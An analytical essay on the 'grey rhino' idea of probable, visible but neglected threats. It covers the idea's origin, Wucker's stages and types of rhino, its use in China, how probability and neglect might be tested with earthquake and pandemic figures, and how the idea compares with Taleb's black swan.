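# Grey rhinos: probable, visible threats that go unaddressed, and whether an AI catastrophe is one

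## What a grey rhino is and where the idea came from

A grey rhino is a threat that is highly probable, large in its effects and plainly visible, yet neglected by the people able to deal with it. The American writer and policy analyst Michele Wucker introduced the term at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos in January 2013 and developed it in a 2016 book, *The Gray Rhino*. Her examples include debt crises, climate change, unrepaired bridges and companies that cling to an obsolete product. The name deliberately echoes Nassim Nicholas Taleb's "black swan", an extreme event outside the observer's expectations.

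In the book's first chapter, *Meet the Gray Rhino*, Wucker defines the grey rhino as "a highly probable, high-impact threat: something we ought to see coming". Later in the chapter she adds neglect, describing grey rhinos as threats that people ought to see but don't, or that they see and wilfully ignore. She also says that at least some credible experts will have raised the alarm, and that the date and details may stay uncertain even when the outline is clear. Her website broadens the definition to a "danger or opportunity", since the same change can ruin one company and make another, as when the internet threatened the television networks but gave Google its opportunity.

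The chapter opens with a case from the autumn of 2001. Dynegy, an energy company, was planning to buy its rival Enron, whose shares had fallen by 80 percent in a few weeks. Glenn Labhart, Dynegy's chief risk officer, could not work out how Enron calculated its trading profits, and he noticed that it was valuing turbines as though they were shares traded daily. He told the board that the numbers did not seem to add up and that it should investigate further or wait. The board went ahead, but his warning led it to accept a clause that gave Dynegy Enron's most profitable pipeline if things went wrong. Dynegy withdrew from the deal on 28 November, as Enron's share price approached zero.

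Wucker explained how she came to the name in an interview for the magazine of the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals (Jaye, 2017, *Do "Gray Rhinos" Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?*). She was describing something big, dangerous and horned to a friend, who jokingly suggested calling it a black rhino. She looked the animals up and learned that black rhinos and white rhinos are all grey. The usual names suggest a difference in colour and distract from the colour the animals share. Wucker took this as an illustration of how people miss the most obvious fact about a thing in front of them.

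Wucker also wanted an image of something that moves. The "elephant in the room", a problem that everybody sees and nobody mentions, "just stands there", she told Kalb (2016) in *Q&A with Michele Wucker*. People assume that nobody will do anything about the elephant, but a charging rhino leaves them with a choice.

### Argentina and Greece

The idea began with two debt crises. Wucker, then a financial journalist, went to Argentina in early 2001, about nine months before the country defaulted. Debt was rising, output was falling, and money was leaving the country. In *Move Over, Black Swan* (2016), a talk at the Carnegie Council in New York, Wucker recalled that a proposal was going around Wall Street for creditors to write off about 30 percent of Argentina's debt. She wrote about it, and bankers called to tell her that everybody thought the write-down had to happen, but that they would lose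 their jobs if they said so publicly.

Argentina and the banks both had reasons to wait. Argentina had been a favorite of emerging-market investors for a decade and did not want to lose that reputation. The banks were arranging a series of restructurings that solved nothing and added hundreds of millions of dollars in fees to the debt, and the bankers were concerned about their quarterly bonuses. Nobody took up the proposal. Argentina defaulted, and creditors lost more than 70 percent of their money.

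Ten years later, Wucker saw much the same numbers in Greece. Her paper *Chronicle of a Debt Foretold* presented Argentina as the mistake to avoid. She noticed that this time traders, bankers and the financial press talked about the debt constantly. Early in 2012, at the last minute, private creditors agreed to a substantial restructuring. Wucker wanted to know why some people act on a big threat they see coming and others don't.

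The comparison is useful for raising that question but offers little evidence for an answer. The two cases differed in more than candour. Greece's creditors had seen Argentina's losses, and many people feared that a Greek collapse would bring down the euro, which gave the rest of Europe a strong interest in a deal. The gap between 30 and 70 percent is also an inexact measure of the cost of delay, because a country that has shed 30 percent of its debt can still default on the rest. The Greek agreement itself came late, so it shows only that open discussion can accompany a late rescue.

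If Wucker's account of the phone calls is right, the bankers already knew about the danger of an Argentine default but kept quiet because of the consequences of speaking out. A better forecast would therefore probably have changed very little.

### From a talk to a framework

When Wucker gave the Davos address on 26 January 2013, she had only the image and the question. She developed the rest of the model afterwards. In an article for the World Economic Forum, *How can we overcome the most likely risks of 2016?*, she wrote that conversations with leaders since Davos had helped her work out how a grey rhino progresses and what can be done at each point. St. Martin's Press published the book in April 2016. Mats Larsson's review for Investing by the Books, *The Gray Rhino* (2018), describes two introductory chapters, followed by one chapter for each of five stages of response and some concluding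 sections.

The stages are these:

1. Denial: people do not accept that the threat is real, or that it is theirs to deal with.
2. Muddling: they accept the threat but find reasons to put off dealing with it.
3. Diagnosis: they accept the need to act and look for the causes and the right remedy, often quarrelling over both.
4. Panic: the threat seems imminent, which makes them likelier to act and worse at judging how.
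5. Action: they take measures on the scale of the threat, often after the damage.

Wucker modelled the sequence loosely on psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross's five stages of grief, which also start with denial. She treats it as a continuum, and one problem can be at several points on it. In the World Economic Forum article, she placed the refugee crisis of the time in muddling, diagnosis and panic at once. Different groups may also be at different stages. She told Jaye that borrowers, lenders and policymakers would each define the danger in the 2008 financial crisis differently and that each would need a different strategy.

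### Types of rhino

In the same interview, Wucker sorts grey rhinos into four types. A charging rhino needs an immediate response, and the first questions are how fast it is coming and how much harm it will do. Wucker gave Jaye no example, but Hurricane Katrina, an example from her book, fits this type as it approached New Orleans in August 2005. That January, the federal emergency agency had shared a 113-page disaster plan with Louisiana officials, based on a simulation of a very similar storm.

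A recurring rhino has come before, so people have some idea of what to expect. Influenza returns every year, and health authorities spend months working out which strain is most likely to cause trouble. A meta-rhino is a structural fault that weakens the response to other threats. Wucker's example is corporate governance. Directors have often known one another for years and come from the same schools and social background, and she argues that this makes them worse at assessing risks than a more varied group would be. An unidentified rhino is plainly coming, but its nature is still unclear. In 2017 her example was artificial intelligence, chiefly because of what it might do to jobs.

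These labels can overlap. "Charging" describes speed and "recurring" describes precedent, so a bad flu season can be both. There are also more than four types. In her 2016 talk Wucker also spoke of clashing rhinos, where relief from one danger may aggravate another. Her example was the Federal Reserve, which was trying to raise interest rates and had to weigh speculation and the harm to savers against the threat of deflation. The World Economic Forum article includes a "Chimera-Rhino" made up of several linked problems, such as inequality, shortages of water and food, youth unemployment and political instability in the Middle East. One reader on the Goodreads page for *The Gray Rhino* counted nine "configurations" in the book but did not list them.

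### Questions, not a formula

Although the framework has stages and types, Wucker told Jaye that it offers "a way to frame the right questions", not a silver bullet or a clearly outlined plan. The first question is "What is my gray rhino?" Others follow from it. How well am I dealing with it? Have I considered the harm of leaving it alone? Do I have the power to change it, and if I don't, who does? She recommends asking these questions regularly, with a few people who will say unwelcome things.

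Reviewers have found this sensible but slight. Larsson, for Investing by the Books, liked the advice to set up alarms and automatic responses while everyone is still calm. But he thought that Wucker never makes a strong case for the framework, and that the chapters on the stages string together loosely connected stories that add little to the initial outline. A Goodreads reader raised a more serious problem in 2020. The book collects cases in which companies acted on an obvious danger or failed to, but has much less on the opposite error of spending heavily against a threat that turns out to be nothing. This reader found no good method in it for telling the two situations apart beforehand. Wucker's questions help someone who already has a threat in view, but they don't settle whether that threat is a grey rhino.

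### The warning in China

The term had its most visible success in China, where the book was a bestseller by the summer of 2017. Wucker told the Carnegie Council in an interview that a friend had explained its success by saying it made it culturally acceptable to talk about frightening things that people had lacked a tool to discuss. The Argentine bankers of 2001 had been in a similar position.

The Chinese state then took up the term. On 17 July 2017 the *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Chinese Communist Party, ran a front-page editorial on financial risk. Two days earlier, China's leaders had finished the National Financial Work Conference, which meets every five years to set the direction of financial policy. The editorial warned that the country needed to prevent both black swans and grey rhinos, according to the South China Morning Post's translation. Goldkorn (2017), in *China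 to tame 'gray rhinos'*, credited the editorial with popularising the phrase in Chinese business.

Chinese shares fell sharply that Monday. Wucker told Jaye that small-company stocks dropped by nearly 5 percent, and she took this as a clear example of the concept's power. On her website, she quotes CNN Money figures showing that an index of small companies in Shenzhen fell 4.3 percent and that ChiNext, a board for high-tech firms, fell 5.1 percent to its lowest close since early 2015.

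It is unclear how much of the selloff the metaphor caused. Fox Business, in *Xi Jinping's Comments Spook Chinese Stock Markets*, traced the selloff to the conference itself, where President Xi Jinping had stressed the need to rein in debt and announced a new committee to coordinate financial regulation. The editorial may well have sharpened that message. But investors were reacting to the editorial and the weekend's announcements on the same trading day, so we can't tell from the fall in prices whether the words "grey rhino" moved the market by themselves.

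Official use of the term continued after the selloff. About a week later, Xinhua, the state news agency, explained it to English-speaking readers in *Watch out for 'grey rhino' in jungle of financial risks* (2017), which credited Wucker and identified China's own grey rhino as the build-up of financial risk from debt-fuelled investment. Western reporters used the term more personally. *Herd of 'grey rhinos' threatens economy in China* (Bradsher and Wee, 2017) applied it to politically connected tycoons who had built sprawling conglomerates such as Anbang Insurance Group.

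According to SAIF's *Identifying 'gray rhinos' key to reducing their risk* (2017), an article on a Shanghai finance school's site, the office that serves China's top economic policymakers had listed five grey rhinos by the end of August: shadow banking, the property bubble, heavy borrowing by state-owned companies, local government debt and illegal fundraising. In December, Chinese officials were still warning about grey rhinos amid a crackdown on Anbang and three other acquisitive conglomerates (Axios, 2017). The foreign exchange regulator also used the term, which appears in the headline of Yicai Global's *Economic, Financial Market Volatility Poses Biggest Gray Rhino Threat to China*.

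Wucker told Jaye that the government was also using the term as a signal, to prepare the public for hard decisions so that they would come as less of a surprise. By contrast, the bankers who called her in 2001 would not speak publicly. The government's use of the term is odd, because a grey rhino is a neglected threat, and a government that lists a threat and starts to regulate it has at least begun to address it.

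## How probable, visible, large and neglected a threat must be

Wucker puts no number on any of her four conditions: probability, size, visibility and neglect. A metaphor doesn't need numbers, but anyone who uses it to classify threats needs some way to check whether a threat meets the conditions.

### Probability and the time horizon

The missing threshold came up when Wucker took questions after her 2016 talk at the Carnegie Council. An investor asked what animal she would choose for natural disasters such as volcanoes, earthquakes and Ebola. She called many of them recurring rhinos, then brought up *The Really Big One*, Kathryn Schulz's 2015 New Yorker article on the Cascadia subduction zone, a fault off the Pacific Northwest where one of the earth's plates slides beneath another. People had tagged her on social media to suggest that this was a grey rhino, and she had "really struggled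 with it". As she remembered the article, there was a 1-in-10 chance of a magnitude 7.0 earthquake in the next fifty years and a 1-in-30 chance of "a 9.9 or something". She conceded that the line for what counts as probable is "a little bit strange". She relied instead on "when, not if", and added that the timing was a little murky.

The odds in the article are about three times as high as Wucker's. The passage, which appears in Truthdig's *On the Angst Over the 'Big One' Reportedly Headed for Seattle*, gives roughly one in three for a big Cascadia earthquake and one in ten for a very big one. Wucker, speaking on stage, also got the magnitudes wrong. Schulz meant earthquakes of about magnitude 8 and 9, and nobody has ever recorded a 9.9. The largest on record, in Chile in 1960, was a 9.5. Wucker still counted such disasters as grey rhinos at a third of the published odds, so she was probably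 not applying a threshold.

"When, not if" doesn't supply one either, because it is true of any recurring event if one waits long enough. Suppose an event has the same annual hazard, *h*, every year. The chance of getting through one year without it is 1 − *h*, and the chance of getting through *T* years is that number multiplied by itself *T* times. The chance that it happens at least once is therefore

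P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

A threat with a 2 percent chance of occurring each year has an 18 percent chance of occurring within ten years and a 64 percent chance within fifty. It becomes more likely than not after about 35 years. A 10 percent chance over fifty years is equivalent to about 0.2 percent a year, and at that rate the threat takes some 330 years to become more likely than not. Any constant annual chance above zero approaches 100 percent over a long enough period, so a "when, not if" test would count a large asteroid strike as a grey rhino along with next winter's flu.

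This explains how sensible people can describe one threat in opposite terms. *The possibilities and limits of insurance as governance in insuring pandemics* describes pandemics as a "low-probability" type of disaster and, in the next sentence, as "inevitable". The first description is fair for a single year and the second for an open-ended future. "Highly probable" therefore needs a stated period, and the sensible one is the period that the decision at hand covers. The US Geological Survey (USGS) quotes earthquake odds over fifty years because that is about how long a typical building lasts. For a governor with a four-year term, the same hazard of 2 percent a year amounts to a chance of about 8 percent.

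The probability of a threat is often uncertain, even where the evidence is good. Geologists have dated 19 great Cascadia earthquakes over about 10,000 years, partly from the deposits of undersea landslides. *Is the coast toast?* (Stein, Salditch and colleagues, 2017) showed how much the odds depend on how those dates are used. The 18 intervals average 530 years, but the earthquakes came in clusters, and the average within the latest cluster is 326 years. If an earthquake is equally likely every year, the chance of one in the next fifty years is 9.4 percent based on the full record and 15 percent based on the latest cluster. If the likelihood rises as strain builds up between earthquakes, those figures become 7.4 percent and 41 percent.

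Schulz's "one in three" has a similar history. Lovett's *Risk of giant quake off American west coast goes up* reported a study of more than 80 seabed cores that put the fifty-year chance of an earthquake of magnitude 8 or larger at 37 percent, more than double the earlier estimates. USGS's *Earthquake Probabilities and Hazards in the U.S. Pacific Northwest* (2025) gives the current official figures, which are 10 to 15 percent for a magnitude 9 and about 30 percent for a magnitude 8 or above in the southern part of the zone. The lower end of the magnitude 9 range assumes that the hazard is the same every year, which USGS considers reasonable for convenience but probably wrong for a single fault. If the hazard changes from year to year, multiplying together each year's chance of no earthquake gives the chance of none over the whole period.

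### How often pandemics come

Pandemics are a common example of a grey rhino, and two groups have tried to estimate how likely one is in a given year. In *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (2021), Marani, Katul and colleagues compiled a record of epidemics since 1600. They measured each epidemic's intensity as the share of the world's population it killed per year, and fitted a curve to the epidemics that ended before 1945, when vaccines and drugs began to cut outbreaks short. They then combined the curve with the number of outbreaks between 2000 and 2019.

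Marani and colleagues found that very bad epidemics are not much rarer than bad ones. An epidemic as intense as COVID-19, judging by deaths recorded by mid-2021, should come about once in 59 years. One eight times as intense, roughly what modelling suggested COVID-19 could have been in some countries without lockdowns and other measures, should come about once in 209 years, only three and a half times less often. An epidemic to match the influenza of 1918 should come once in 400 years, or once in 127 if new diseases start to emerge three times as fast, which they think is possible.

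The 59-year figure is based on recorded deaths, which were too low. The World Health Organization later estimated 14.9 million excess deaths for 2020 and 2021, a yearly rate about three times the one Marani and colleagues used. Their curve therefore implies that a pandemic as deadly as Covid-19 should be expected between once in 59 years and once in 209 years.

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues later made a higher estimate in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*. They simulated outbreaks on a computer, including their jump from animals and their spread by air travel, instead of relying only on the historical record. They put the chance of a pandemic with COVID-19's death toll at 2 to 3 percent a year, and the average toll of respiratory pandemics at 2.5 million deaths a year. They regard this as a lower bound because they left out laboratory accidents,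 deliberate releases and germs unknown to science. *Global health 2050* relies on their modelling for its section on pandemic risk.

| Event | Chance per year | 10 years | 50 years | 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magnitude 9 Cascadia earthquake, constant hazard (USGS) | 0.2% | 2% | 10% | 18% |
| Epidemic as intense as 1918 influenza (Marani and colleagues) | 0.25% | 2% | 12% | 22% |
| COVID-like epidemic without countermeasures (Marani and colleagues) | 0.5% | 5% | 21% | 38% |
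| COVID-like epidemic at recorded deaths (Marani and colleagues) | 1.7% | 16% | 57% | 82% |
| Pandemic with COVID-19's death toll (Madhav and colleagues) | 2–3% | 18–26% | 64–78% | 87–95% |

Duke-NUS's *Large pandemics are statistically more likely than we thought*, a news item about the 2021 paper, mixes up the rows. It pairs a 2 percent annual chance with a 38 percent chance for someone born in 2000 "by now". In the paper, the 38 percent is the chance of the more severe event over a hundred-year lifetime. At 2 percent a year, the chance over a century would be 87 percent.

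Critics at the University of Leeds think Madhav and colleagues' numbers are far too high. REPPARE's *When models and reality clash* (2024) argues that the model relies on deaths from before antibiotics, and that part of the apparent rise in outbreaks comes from better tests. It adds that tuberculosis, the deadliest endemic infection, kills 1.3 million people a year, about half the average attributed to pandemics. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* similarly criticises a different estimate, 3.3 million deaths a year, because including the 1918 influenza makes it almost ten times as high.

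The objection is stronger against the average death toll than against the frequency. One event accounts for most of that average, so any doubt about whether it could recur at that scale makes the average doubtful too. The frequency of 2 to 3 percent a year is in line with a crude count, since two pandemics in a little over a century, those of 1918 and 2020, reached COVID-19's toll. But two events are too few to settle the argument, because they are statistically compatible with any frequency from about 0.2 to 7 percent a year.

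### The chance if nothing is done

A probability estimate also has to state whether it assumes that people act on the threat. If people see a threat and deal with it, it becomes improbable, and on a plain reading of the definition it was never a grey rhino. Wucker wants to give credit to people who act in time, so she needs the probability that the threat would have had if nobody had acted. Marani and colleagues' two figures for COVID-19 illustrate one way to separate these cases, since one uses the deaths that occurred and the other uses the deaths expected without interventions.

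"Nothing" is hard to define, though. During the West African Ebola epidemic of 2013 to 2016, some models predicted millions of deaths, and the reported toll was 11,323. Leach, MacGregor and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Disease Preparedness*, attribute part of the difference to villagers and front-line workers, who learned how the infection spread and changed how they held funerals, visited and cared for the sick. The models had underestimated this. A forecast that assumes people won't change their behaviour is rarely realistic, and it makes almost any threat look probable. A fairer baseline includes the reactions people would have anyway and leaves out only the special effort under discussion. Even then, nobody can observe what would have happened without that effort, so a disaster averted and a false alarm can look much the same afterwards.

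### Large for whom

Wucker applies the term at every scale. She told the Carnegie Council about a friend who called the end of her marriage a grey rhino, and she put the fragmentation of the European Union at the top of her list of policy threats. "Large" therefore has to mean large relative to whoever faces the threat, since a loss that would ruin a household would barely affect a government.

A threat's size also depends on what one counts. Madhav and colleagues count deaths, because countries report them more reliably than infections, and leave out lost schooling and economic damage. REPPARE would count years of life lost, which gives more weight to diseases that kill the young. Marani and colleagues divide deaths by time as well as by population, reasoning that hospitals cope better with the same number of deaths spread over more years. A rare pandemic can therefore overwhelm hospitals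 when a steady disease with the same average toll does not.

Probability and size can't be fixed separately, either. USGS estimates an 85 percent chance of a deep earthquake of magnitude 6.5 or more near Puget Sound within fifty years, based on only three earthquakes, in 1949, 1965 and 2001. Such an earthquake would probably do serious damage in Seattle. The chance of a full Cascadia rupture over the same period is 10 to 15 percent, and the federal emergency agency projected that it would kill nearly 13,000 people. Whether "the Pacific Northwest earthquake" is highly probable depends on which of the two one means. Madhav and colleagues use an exceedance curve, which gives the annual chance of an event at least as bad as each level of severity. Someone who calls a threat both probable and large ought to be able to point to one place on such a curve where it is both.

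### Visible to whom, and which part

Seeing a threat can mean knowing what will happen, how it will happen and when. For Cascadia, the first two are clear. Tree rings from drowned coastal forests and Japanese records of a tsunami date the last great earthquake to 26 January 1700, and geologists understand how the strain accumulates, but nobody knows when the next one will come. Most people living on the coast see little sign of the threat because the fault produces very few small earthquakes, so the threat is visible to them only if they have heard about it from geologists and believe them.

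Cholera in Haiti was the opposite case. Leach and colleagues describe the outbreak of October 2010 as a total surprise in a country that had never had one before. Yet even before that year's earthquake, only half the people of Port-au-Prince had access to latrines and a third to tap water. Anyone could see that a waterborne disease would spread if it arrived, but hardly anyone foresaw the trigger, which was a United Nations peacekeeper carrying cholera into the country. People argued over the source until gene sequencing settled the question.

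People who use the term loosely tend to apply it to a particular event when only the general danger was visible. Fortune (2026) reported a comment on corporate security that called the Nancy Guthrie kidnapping case a grey rhino and explained the term as "obvious in retrospect". Security advisers may well have warned for years that criminals would target the relatives of prominent people, but such warnings would have made only the type of crime visible, not this kidnapping. "Obvious in retrospect" is also too weak a test, because nearly every disaster would meet it.

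A stricter test would look for warnings with dates, from people with relevant knowledge, that reached somebody able to act. Wucker did something like this for her 2016 list. She charted which threats came up most, and how high they ranked, in the annual risk lists of the World Economic Forum, the consultancy Eurasia Group, insurers, banks and others. This is a workable measure of what professional risk analysts see, but they read one another's lists, so ten mentions may represent fewer than ten independent opinions. Counting mentions also favours the most discussed threats, which may be less neglected than the ones nobody lists.

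### A break-even test for neglect

Every threat could receive more money and attention than it does, so calling one neglected requires a standard. One standard is to compare the cost of a remedy with the damage it would prevent. Fan, Jamison and Summers estimated the damage side of this comparison for influenza, combining the risk of a pandemic with its expected severity to get an average annual loss.

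A disaster that would cost 10 trillion dollars and has a 2 percent chance of happening each year has an expected loss of 200 billion dollars a year. A measure that cuts the chance to 1.8 percent saves 20 billion a year on average, so it is worth paying up to that much for it. If such a measure costs 5 billion a year and nobody pays for it, the threat is neglected, but if the cheapest one costs 50 billion a year, leaving the threat alone may be reasonable, even if it is frightening.

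Real proposals fall in this range. *Natural Spillover Risk and Disease Outbreaks* cites a 2022 call by Vora and colleagues for about 20 billion dollars a year to stop viruses passing from animals to people. REPPARE quotes an estimate by the World Health Organization and the World Bank that pandemic preparedness needs 31.1 billion a year in total. With the figures above, the 31.1 billion programme would pay for itself if it cut the expected loss by 16 percent. With Marani and colleagues' frequency of once in 209 years and the same 10 trillion loss, it would have to cut the expected loss by 65 percent. The rarer event would presumably cause a larger loss, which would narrow the gap. The disagreement over frequency is therefore also a disagreement over whether the threat is neglected. Madhav and colleagues acknowledge that better surveillance and new vaccine platforms might have only a modest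 return if severe pandemics come once in a century.

The test treats neglect as a matter of degree, so it can include the risks that Chinese officials called grey rhinos while they were regulating them. A government can act on a threat and still do too little, or its actions can fail. The United States and the United Kingdom had the highest scores in a 2019 index of health security, but Leach and colleagues place them among the worst performers against COVID-19.

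The sum ignores the fact that people reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid ruin, which is why they buy insurance. It also ignores that money for one threat comes out of the budget for another, so a measure can pass the test without being the top priority. The test also depends on there being a remedy. Wucker raised this when asked about earthquakes. She noted that warning systems exist for tsunamis and hurricanes, while for some other hazards people can do little except move or accept the risk.

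### Robertson's case for ranking by impact

Many organisations rank risks by scoring likelihood and impact, often from one to five, and multiplying the scores. On that scale, a catastrophe with the lowest likelihood and the highest impact gets a five, the same as a trivial nuisance that happens all the time. In *Rhinos and risk assessments*, crisis-management consultant Jo Robertson (2020) argues that organisations should drop outdated risk formulas and give more weight to an event's potential impact than to its likelihood.

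This has some merit. Managers can often work out what losing their main factory would cost, but have little idea how likely it is, and anyone who would rather not pay for precautions has a reason to guess low. Robertson (2024), in *Planning for grey rhino risks*, defines grey rhinos as "high-impact but seemingly low-probability" risks that people push aside in the hope that nothing will happen soon. That looks like the opposite of Wucker's "highly probable", but the word "seemingly" allows for both, since a risk of 2 percent a year seems low but adds up over time. *Overseeing Gray Rhino Risks*, from the US company directors' association NACD, goes further. It suggests that boards ask about "the least-likely gray rhino risk", which more or less drops the condition that the threat be probable.

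Without a probability requirement, the category has no clear boundary. One can always imagine a worse disaster, and ranking by impact alone puts the most extreme scenario first. Suppose two disasters would each cost 10 trillion dollars, but one has a 2 percent chance of happening each year and the other a chance of one in 500,000. They rank equally on impact, but the expected loss is 200 billion dollars a year for the first and 20 million for the second. A government that spent equally on both would waste most of the second budget. Robertson's rule is a poor guide to how much to spend on each threat. It works better for choosing which threats to examine and which to cover with cheap general plans, such as backup sites and emergency contacts.

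### Threats without a probability

All of this assumes that somebody can estimate how likely a threat is. Leach and colleagues doubt that planners usually can. They distinguish risk, where the outcomes and their likelihoods are known, from three other conditions. Under uncertainty, people know what might happen but not how likely it is. Under ambiguity, they disagree about what the outcomes are or mean. Under ignorance, they don't know what might happen. Nipah virus was at first a case of ignorance. When pig farmers and abattoir workers in Malaysia fell ill in 1998, investigators first blamed Japanese encephalitis. Nobody had identified Nipah yet, so nobody could have estimated the chance of an outbreak.

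A commission on global health risks concluded in 2016 that the probability of a pandemic could not be estimated precisely, but that the case for more investment was easy to make. Both can be true because the break-even test can also be used to work out how probable a disaster must be for a measure to be worth its cost. If a measure costs 1 billion dollars a year and would cut the chance of a 10-trillion-dollar disaster by a tenth, it is worth funding whenever the annual probability of the disaster is above 0.1 percent. Decision-makers need only judge whether the probability is likely to be higher than that. A threat can therefore be neglected in this sense even if nobody can show that it is highly probable, and so without meeting Wucker's first condition.

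Ambiguity is a bigger problem for the test, because people have to agree on what they stand to lose. In the Ebola epidemic, outside teams and many villagers disagreed about burials in a way that no estimate of the hazard would have settled. The teams saw a quick, sealed burial as a way to prevent infection, while the villagers believed it could keep the dead person from becoming a good ancestor and bring disaster on the community.

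Madhav and colleagues take nearly the opposite view of the missing probabilities. They think planners neglect pandemics partly because planners see them as random and unpredictable, and that usable probabilities would help to break the cycle of panic and neglect. The two views can be partly reconciled. Nobody could have given odds for Nipah in 1997, but Marani and colleagues can give odds for a new epidemic of some kind because they count epidemics of all diseases together, over four centuries. Their method needs a record of similar past events, which some threats lack.

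## How a grey rhino differs from a black swan and other surprises

Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a former derivatives trader who became a professor of risk engineering, started with threats that have no record of similar events. Before Europeans reached Australia, they believed that all swans were white, and every swan they had seen was white. A single black swan disproved this. Taleb used "black swan" as a name for events that show how little people can learn from experience alone.

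*On the Plumage of Birds*, the prologue to Taleb's *The Black Swan* (2007), defines a black swan by three criteria. The event is an outlier, because nothing in the past convincingly points to its possibility. It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people invent explanations that make it look predictable. The impact may be good or bad, so Taleb's examples include the spread of the internet as well as the war of 1914 and the stock market crash of 1987.

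### The turkey and the butcher

Taleb's best-known example is a turkey. People feed it every day, and each meal strengthens its belief that they are looking out for its interests, until they kill it on the Wednesday before Thanksgiving (reprinted in HedgeNordic's *The Thanksgiving turkey-black swan dilemma*, 2015). In *The Fourth Quadrant*, Taleb (2008) wrote that the turkey was fed for 1,000 days and compared it to the banks that were failing that year.

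A rule of thumb from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how badly the turkey's experience misleads it. If something has happened on every one of *n* days, the rule puts the chance that it won't happen the next day at 1/(*n* + 2). The turkey would estimate the danger at about 8 percent after ten days and about 0.1 percent after 1,000 days, and its estimate would be lowest on the day it dies.

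The slaughter surprises Taleb's turkey but not the butcher, who has known the date all along. Taleb considers this difference between observers essential, and he calls the search for an "objective" black swan the most severe mistake people make in interpreting his idea. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were a black swan for the victims but not for the men who planned them.

Whether a threat is a grey rhino also depends on the observer. Suppose an older turkey had survived the previous November's slaughter and told the others about it. The next slaughter would then be a probable, large and visible threat. If the gate stood open and the flock stayed for the food, they would also be neglecting it.

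Corporate scandals divide observers in the same way. *Swans, Rhinos and Elephants Are Animating Risk Debates* (Kutler, 2021) describes a report by the risk-services firm Aon on 300 crises that damaged companies' reputations over 40 years. More than a third arose from misconduct or other failures of governance. Aon calls such crises "grey swans", meaning events that people can imagine but consider unlikely. But Wucker told Jaye that people inside Wells Fargo, Volkswagen and the airbag maker Takata knew there was a problem and did nothing to fix it. An outside shareholder could reasonably think a scandal at any one company unlikely, but it was a grey rhino for the employees who knew about the problem.

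In the Federal Reserve working paper *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, Barth and Schreft (2025) reject the idea that whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer. They also object to defining black swans as rare, because calling an event rare requires some idea of how often it happens. They reserve the term for events outside human experience that overturn the common understanding of what is possible, even if someone had imagined them beforehand.

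This gives regulators a single answer but ignores who knew what. The paper includes a tool for classifying an event afterwards by how far governments intervened, how much news coverage there was, whether authorities set up new forms of cooperation, how firms adapted and whether legislators passed new laws. All five describe the response, so the tool can't separate a grey rhino from a black swan. A disaster that experts had predicted for years and governments had ignored could provoke the same headlines and emergency laws as one that nobody had imagined. Barth and Schreft do say that the tool won't always settle how to classify an event.

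### Prepare for anything, or deal with what is coming

Taleb and Wucker disagree about why people come to harm. Taleb thinks people are harmed by events they did not expect. In *On the Plumage of Birds*, he argues that if people had expected the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, fewer of them would have lived in the areas it struck and there would have been a warning system. He concludes that "what you know cannot really hurt you".

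Wucker's book has many examples of people who were hurt by something they knew about. When Hurricane Katrina struck, for example, officials already had a plan for such a storm. Taleb could reply that officials who do too little with such a plan don't really expect the storm. But then anyone who fails to act would count as not knowing, and his claim that what people know doesn't hurt them would be true by definition.

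The disagreement affects who can be blamed. People can't fairly be blamed for failing to predict a true black swan, but they can be blamed for leaving a bank or a power grid so fragile that any large shock would break it. With a grey rhino, people who saw the threat and had the power to act must explain why they didn't.

Taleb advises people to stop trying to predict extreme events and to become robust to them. In *The Fourth Quadrant* he recommends spare capacity even where it looks wasteful. On one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs handled 24 times its average daily volume of transactions, and he asks whether 29 times would have made the system fail. Electricity grids run with so little slack that they can't cope with an unexpected surge. The book's *Glossary* also describes a "barbell strategy", in which a person protects most of their assets against every kind of uncertainty and puts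 a small part into high-risk bets that could benefit from a surprise.

Wucker's advice starts with a particular threat. If there are several, she told Jaye, people should ask which is coming fastest, which would do the most harm, and whether one measure would address more than one. She suggested that renewable energy could help China with both pollution and jobs. She also recommended starting with problems where people broadly agree on a solution.

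Wucker and Taleb give conflicting advice about the danger of doing the wrong thing. Wucker told Jaye that the worst response to a charging rhino is to do nothing, because even a mistaken decision can disrupt the situation and lead to a better outcome. Her example was New Coke. Customers hated the new recipe, but after Coca-Cola brought back the old one, its market share rose above the level before the change. Taleb is far more worried about harmful remedies. He compares policymakers who misunderstand cause and effect to a child playing with a chemistry kit, and he accuses risk managers of creating more risk than they remove. New Coke is weak evidence against him, since the company could undo its mistake within months. Wucker's advice suits reversible decisions like that one better than irreversible ones, where Taleb's caution makes more sense.

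Often, though, the same precaution serves both purposes. A bank with enough capital to absorb a 10 percent fall in its assets will survive such a fall whether or not anyone predicted it. Barth and Schreft recommend such buffers, along with public backstops and automatic stabilisers, which take effect in a crisis without a new decision. They expect private firms to hold too little in reserve, because each firm's weakness reduces what the others gain from being strong. General reserves are expensive, however, and they don't prevent disasters. If inspectors know a particular bridge is failing, repairing it is likely to be cheaper and more useful than expanding the emergency services.

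People get little thanks for either kind of preparation. Taleb imagines a legislator who forces airlines to fit locked, bulletproof cockpit doors just before 11 September 2001. The attacks never happen, the airlines complain about the cost, and voters remove the legislator from office.

### "Nobody saw it coming"

Wucker and others who prefer her term have two complaints about the black swan. One is that the label excuses people who failed to act. *gray rhino*, a page on Wucker's website, describes it as a convenient "nobody saw it coming" cop-out for portfolio managers and policymakers. Kutler reports that after the February 2021 deep freeze in Texas, Wucker wrote that she had lost count of the crises people insisted on calling black swans despite plentiful warnings. The National's *To avoid the next pandemic you need to know the difference* recalls leaders crying "Black swan!" after 2008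 and argues that such excuses have made it easy for everyone to dodge responsibility. Drucker Forum's *Forget the Black Swan* makes the same accusation against executives who used the phrase about COVID-19, though people still dispute how to classify the pandemic.

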